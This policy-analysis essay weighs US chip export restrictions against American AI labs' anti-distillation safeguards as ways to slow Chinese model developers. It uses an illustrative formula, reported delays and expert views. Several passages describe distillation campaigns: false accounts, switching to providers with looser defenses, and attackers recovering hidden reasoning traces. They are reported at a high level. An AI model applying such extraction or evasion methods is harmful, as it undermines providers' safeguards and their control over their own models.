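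The scarcity argument will weaken if Chinese production grows as planned. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced output fivefold over two years, and Huawei has moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. The number of Huawei chips running in hubs in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence than announcements of deals. If Huawei exports chips in large numbers while Chinese customers are still waiting for them, Beijing is probably willing to accept shortages at home to gain a foothold abroad, and scarcity protects the hubs less than supporters of the argument think.

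Who buys the Huawei chips will also matter. If ByteDance puts them in a rented data hall in Johor, it is replacing its own blocked supply, and Malaysia's preferences have little to do with it. If a Malaysian bank or telecommunications company chooses Huawei, the critics' fear is more plausible. BIS could use its licensing records to compare local companies that got their Nvidia chips quickly with similar ones that had to wait. If the companies that waited turned to Huawei much more often, the licensing system would be the most likely cause, and BIS could reduce the effect by approving such companies faster.

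The best test of the argument about using pressure only once is whether Chinese developers can do without American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that "the real benchmark" will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. If such models come close to the American ones by 2028, a later cut-off would achieve little; otherwise, American chips will still be worth bargaining over.

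## Restricting computing power and models together

Chinese developers came under pressure over both models and chips in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI began acting more aggressively against distillation in September, and the American chip rule followed in November. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that together the two amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). But two restrictions don't always achieve more than one. Whether they do depends on what a company uses chips and model accounts for, and on how easily it can replace either.

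### A simple illustration

One formula gives the share of its former access that a restricted company keeps in one channel:

R = 1 − s · c · (1 − r · q)

Here s is the share of supply within the restricting state's reach, and c is the compliance the state achieves. Their product is the share of access the restriction blocks. The company then replaces a share r of the blocked access with something of quality q, where 1 means as good as the original. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

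For computing power, suppose s is 0.9, c is 0.7, r is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The restriction blocks 63 percent of the company's access, and the company makes up 30 percent of that loss with substitutes such as Huawei chips, so R is 0.56. If better cooperation from hub governments raises compliance, c, to 0.9, R falls to 0.43.

For models, suppose that s is 0.95, c is 0.8, r is 0.9 and q is 0.8. The restriction then blocks 76 percent of access, more than in the compute channel. Yet R falls only to 0.79, because open-weight models and other suppliers replace most of what the company lost. Even perfect compliance would lower R only to 0.73, so better enforcement achieves little in the model channel as long as the replacements are this good.

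The two results can combine in three ways. If a company needs both chips and model access, the scarcer one limits it, so the combined result is the lower of the two. If each contributes separately, the average is a reasonable summary. If either one is enough, the company uses whichever it has more of, so the combined result is the higher of the two. An unrestricted channel counts as 1.

| Restriction | Company needs both (minimum) | Contributions add up (average) | Either is enough (maximum) |
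| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power only | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Models only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both, with better hub cooperation on chips | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

If the company needs both chips and models, limits on chips leave it with 0.56, and adding limits on models changes nothing. If either is enough, a single restriction does nothing, and both together still leave it with 0.79. Better hub cooperation on chips has no effect in that case, because the company is relying on models. Each restriction helps regardless of the other only when the contributions of chips and models are additive.

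The formula treats the channels as independent, but they aren't. A company that loses its chips has more reason to seek access to a strong American model, and a company that loses access to an American model needs chips to run an open-weight one.

### What different companies need

For a company that only wants to use a model, either channel is usually enough. Northlake's subsidiary can keep running a chatbot under both current restrictions, because one rented server with an open-weight model stays far below the chip limit. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology firm Inspired AI, told AFP that the chip restrictions had barely affected companies that build AI into their products, because very few of them train their own models.

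Developers of leading models use the two channels at different stages. *Pretraining* builds a model's basic abilities from a huge amount of data and takes a great deal of computing power. *Post-training* then refines how the model performs particular tasks, and the outputs of a stronger model are most useful at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will therefore affect Chinese releases sooner, while limits on rented chips will mainly hold back the large pretraining runs for the next flagship models, as Lin reports. If Chan is right, the two restrictions delay different releases, so their contributions come closest to adding up.

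Distillation can also replace some computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes from patchy evidence that it can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several times over, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If a Chinese developer has 10% of its rival's chips and distillation triples what it gets out of them, it performs as if it had 30%. Losing half its chips would reduce that to 15%, losing distillation would reduce it to 10%, and losing both would reduce it to 5%.

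Anthropic makes the stronger claim that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips, but the arithmetic does not support it. If the claim were true, a chip restriction would also block distillation, and the model restriction would add little. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a student model with 32 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A single H100 at full speed could do this in nine days. Even training on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would occupy about 225 H100s for a day, well below the limit in the chip rule.

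Anthropic's claim about the finished model is better supported. A developer still needs a strong model to start from and many chips for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The model has to produce those attempts itself, so a developer cannot buy them from an American supplier.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence of both restrictions affecting one model is a late-November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the plans of Z.AI and Moonshot. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One source said this was partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release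 the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

In this account, each restriction causes its own delay, as we would expect if their effects add up. But only the distillation delay had already happened. The chip delay was a forecast about a week-old rule, and data centers may keep serving existing customers until February 17. "Partly" also allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4, and a developer can easily underestimate how long such a jump will take. A late company also has an interest in blaming Washington, though Z.AI itself did not immediately comment.

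Moonshot's sources discussed only chips. The company usually puts out a major release about every six months, and it expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If the interval is inversely proportional to computing power, a doubling means that about half of the computing power Moonshot uses for development is overseas. On the same assumption, the 0.56 in the illustration would lengthen the interval from six months to almost eleven. The two results are close only by coincidence, because the inputs to the formula are invented.

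Moonshot has apparently lost some of that access already. It withdrew from a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, according to SBS's *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information. At the late November price, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, nearly 11 times the limit in the rule. If the deal ran for three years, it would still cover more than three times the limit.

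DeepSeek's estimate covers the other channel, distillation. According to SBS, someone at the company calculated that its models could fall nine months behind the best American ones if it could no longer distill American models at all, compared with three to six months now. The estimate comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete block, which nobody has achieved. It cannot simply be added to Moonshot's figure, which measures the time between Moonshot's own releases, not its lag behind a rival.

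### Moving from Claude to GPT-6 to Gemini

The illustration assumed that customers can replace most of the model access they lose, as developers who distill models have so far done. On October 12 Anthropic announced that, according to early evidence, new safeguards had cut the data that unauthorized distillers could take from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a distillation campaign's start. Later that month The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models (recounted in The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). Sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies toward OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser.

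OpenAI then strengthened its defenses. The most valuable thing to extract from a model is its *reasoning trace*, the working it writes out before it answers, which American companies normally hide from customers. In OpenAI's internal tests, attackers recovered the hidden reasoning from earlier requests 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). In early December, Chinese developers were rushing to distill Google's latest models instead, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

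None of these moves has been publicly proven. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody outside the companies has published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the Astra campaigns, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The pattern is still plausible. If it is real, Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent figure measures the drop in data leaving Claude, not the drop in data reaching Chinese developers.

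The replacements have drawbacks. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the Chinese publication 36Kr that getting useful data may now take ten attempts instead of one, and that his team then has to filter and clean it. Chinese developers told The Information that American models give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. One developer also believed that the newest models leave a kind of fingerprint in their answers by using slightly unusual words.

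The safeguards lower both r and q. If Google closed its models to distillers too, and r fell from 0.9 to 0.3 with everything else unchanged, model access would fall from 0.79 to 0.42. With both restrictions in force, the combined result would be 0.42 if the developer needs both channels, 0.49 if they add up and 0.56 if either is enough. Better hub cooperation on chips achieves about as much in the first case and much less in the others. Cooperation among three or four American companies may therefore achieve more than the help of another hub government, and it needs no treaty. A developer could still distill a Chinese open-weight model, so r is unlikely to reach zero.

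### How much distillation contributes

The gain from a two-channel restriction depends on how much Chinese models owe to American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on the subject. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes examples:

- In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
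- In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026 researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model for that job.

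In January, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that supports distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, though the government documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models.

The review shows that distillation is common in China, but not how much it improves the leading models. Most of the examples concern small models and particular skills, and a company running a distillation campaign through false accounts would be unlikely to describe it in a patent. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms,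 data and model design.

The benefit was uneven in laboratory tests. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning traces from commercial American models. Its score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on questions and answers alone raised it only to about 3 percent. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it scored between 12 and 16 percent with the traces and 11 percent without them. The experiment supports the companies' decision to hide reasoning traces, but results from a model with 3 billion parameters are a poor guide to the effect on one a thousand times larger.

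Some American researchers think the issue of distillation is overrated. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open model Olmo 3, called distillation "a shortcut to more compute" in his February Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. He still thought distillation was almost impossible to prevent, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop it.

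By August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that distillation was losing importance because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. A developer uses the American model's answers to get started in a new field and then does most of the training on its own chips. Z.AI said it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 solely by scaling up post-training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, adds that DeepSeek had already shown with R1 that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without examples from another model, though less efficiently.

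If they are right, chips are the scarcer input, and the situation is close to the case in which limits on models add nothing. The reports from November suggest otherwise. One of Reuters' sources on GLM-5.5 blamed the safeguards for part of its delay, and someone who works in AI training data told 36Kr that measures against distillation might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip limits. Both views could be correct at different times. A developer that suddenly loses its usual source of data has to build a replacement, for example by paying Chinese experts to write solutions. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback of this kind, worse for independent developers than for large companies with their own data.

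Almost everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that others distill, and Chinese companies want credit for their own research. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so its researchers have reason to see the practice as ordinary. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used both Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. The claim about Fable is doubtful, because Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then again from July 1, and K3 was already unsettling American stock markets in July. Lambert concluded from this timing that Fable probably had no influence on K3.

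### Using one restriction to enforce the other

The US government can also punish conduct in one channel with penalties in the other. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that covert, industrial-scale distillation could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations where it amounts to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique, but that they were open to acting against actual theft.

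Listing a developer that already needs a license for advanced chips would add little to the chip restrictions it faces, though the listing would deter banks and suppliers. A listing would matter more in a hub such as Malaysia, whose government might warn data centers about a company listed for distillation, as it did about Megaspeed. The government would then be helping to punish the misuse of model accounts, even if it saw no reason to police those accounts itself.

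Moonshot already stands to lose its overseas chips under the November rule, so the threat of losing them gives it no further reason to stop distilling. BIS could restore the incentive by offering licenses under the data center control to developers that stop. It has the discretion to do this because it reviews these applications case by case. But it would need a reliable way to check that a developer had stopped, and only the model companies have the evidence.

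### Separating the two effects in 2027

Comparing Chinese developers could show which restriction has more effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. If the chip rule matters most, Moonshot and Alibaba should slow down more than DeepSeek after February. If the safeguards against distillation matter most, developers that relied on outputs from American models should slow down wherever their chips are, and the slowdown should have begun before the chip rule took effect.

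Benchmarks can blur that comparison. In late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, but it had changed its method in the preceding weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of any apparent widening of the gap since the summer may come from the new tests. Release dates also mislead. Lambert thinks Z.AI releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. If American companies held their models back for longer, the gap between public models would shrink even if both restrictions were working.

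Policymakers would also need to decide how wide the gap should be. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts hearing from several people in Washington that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would give the United States enough of a lead to slow its own AI development safely. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If two extra months are enough, the safeguards American companies have already built might provide them without any hub's help. If the aim is a lead of a year or more, DeepSeek's own estimate of nine months suggests that ending distillation would not be enough, and the chip rule would have to make up the difference.
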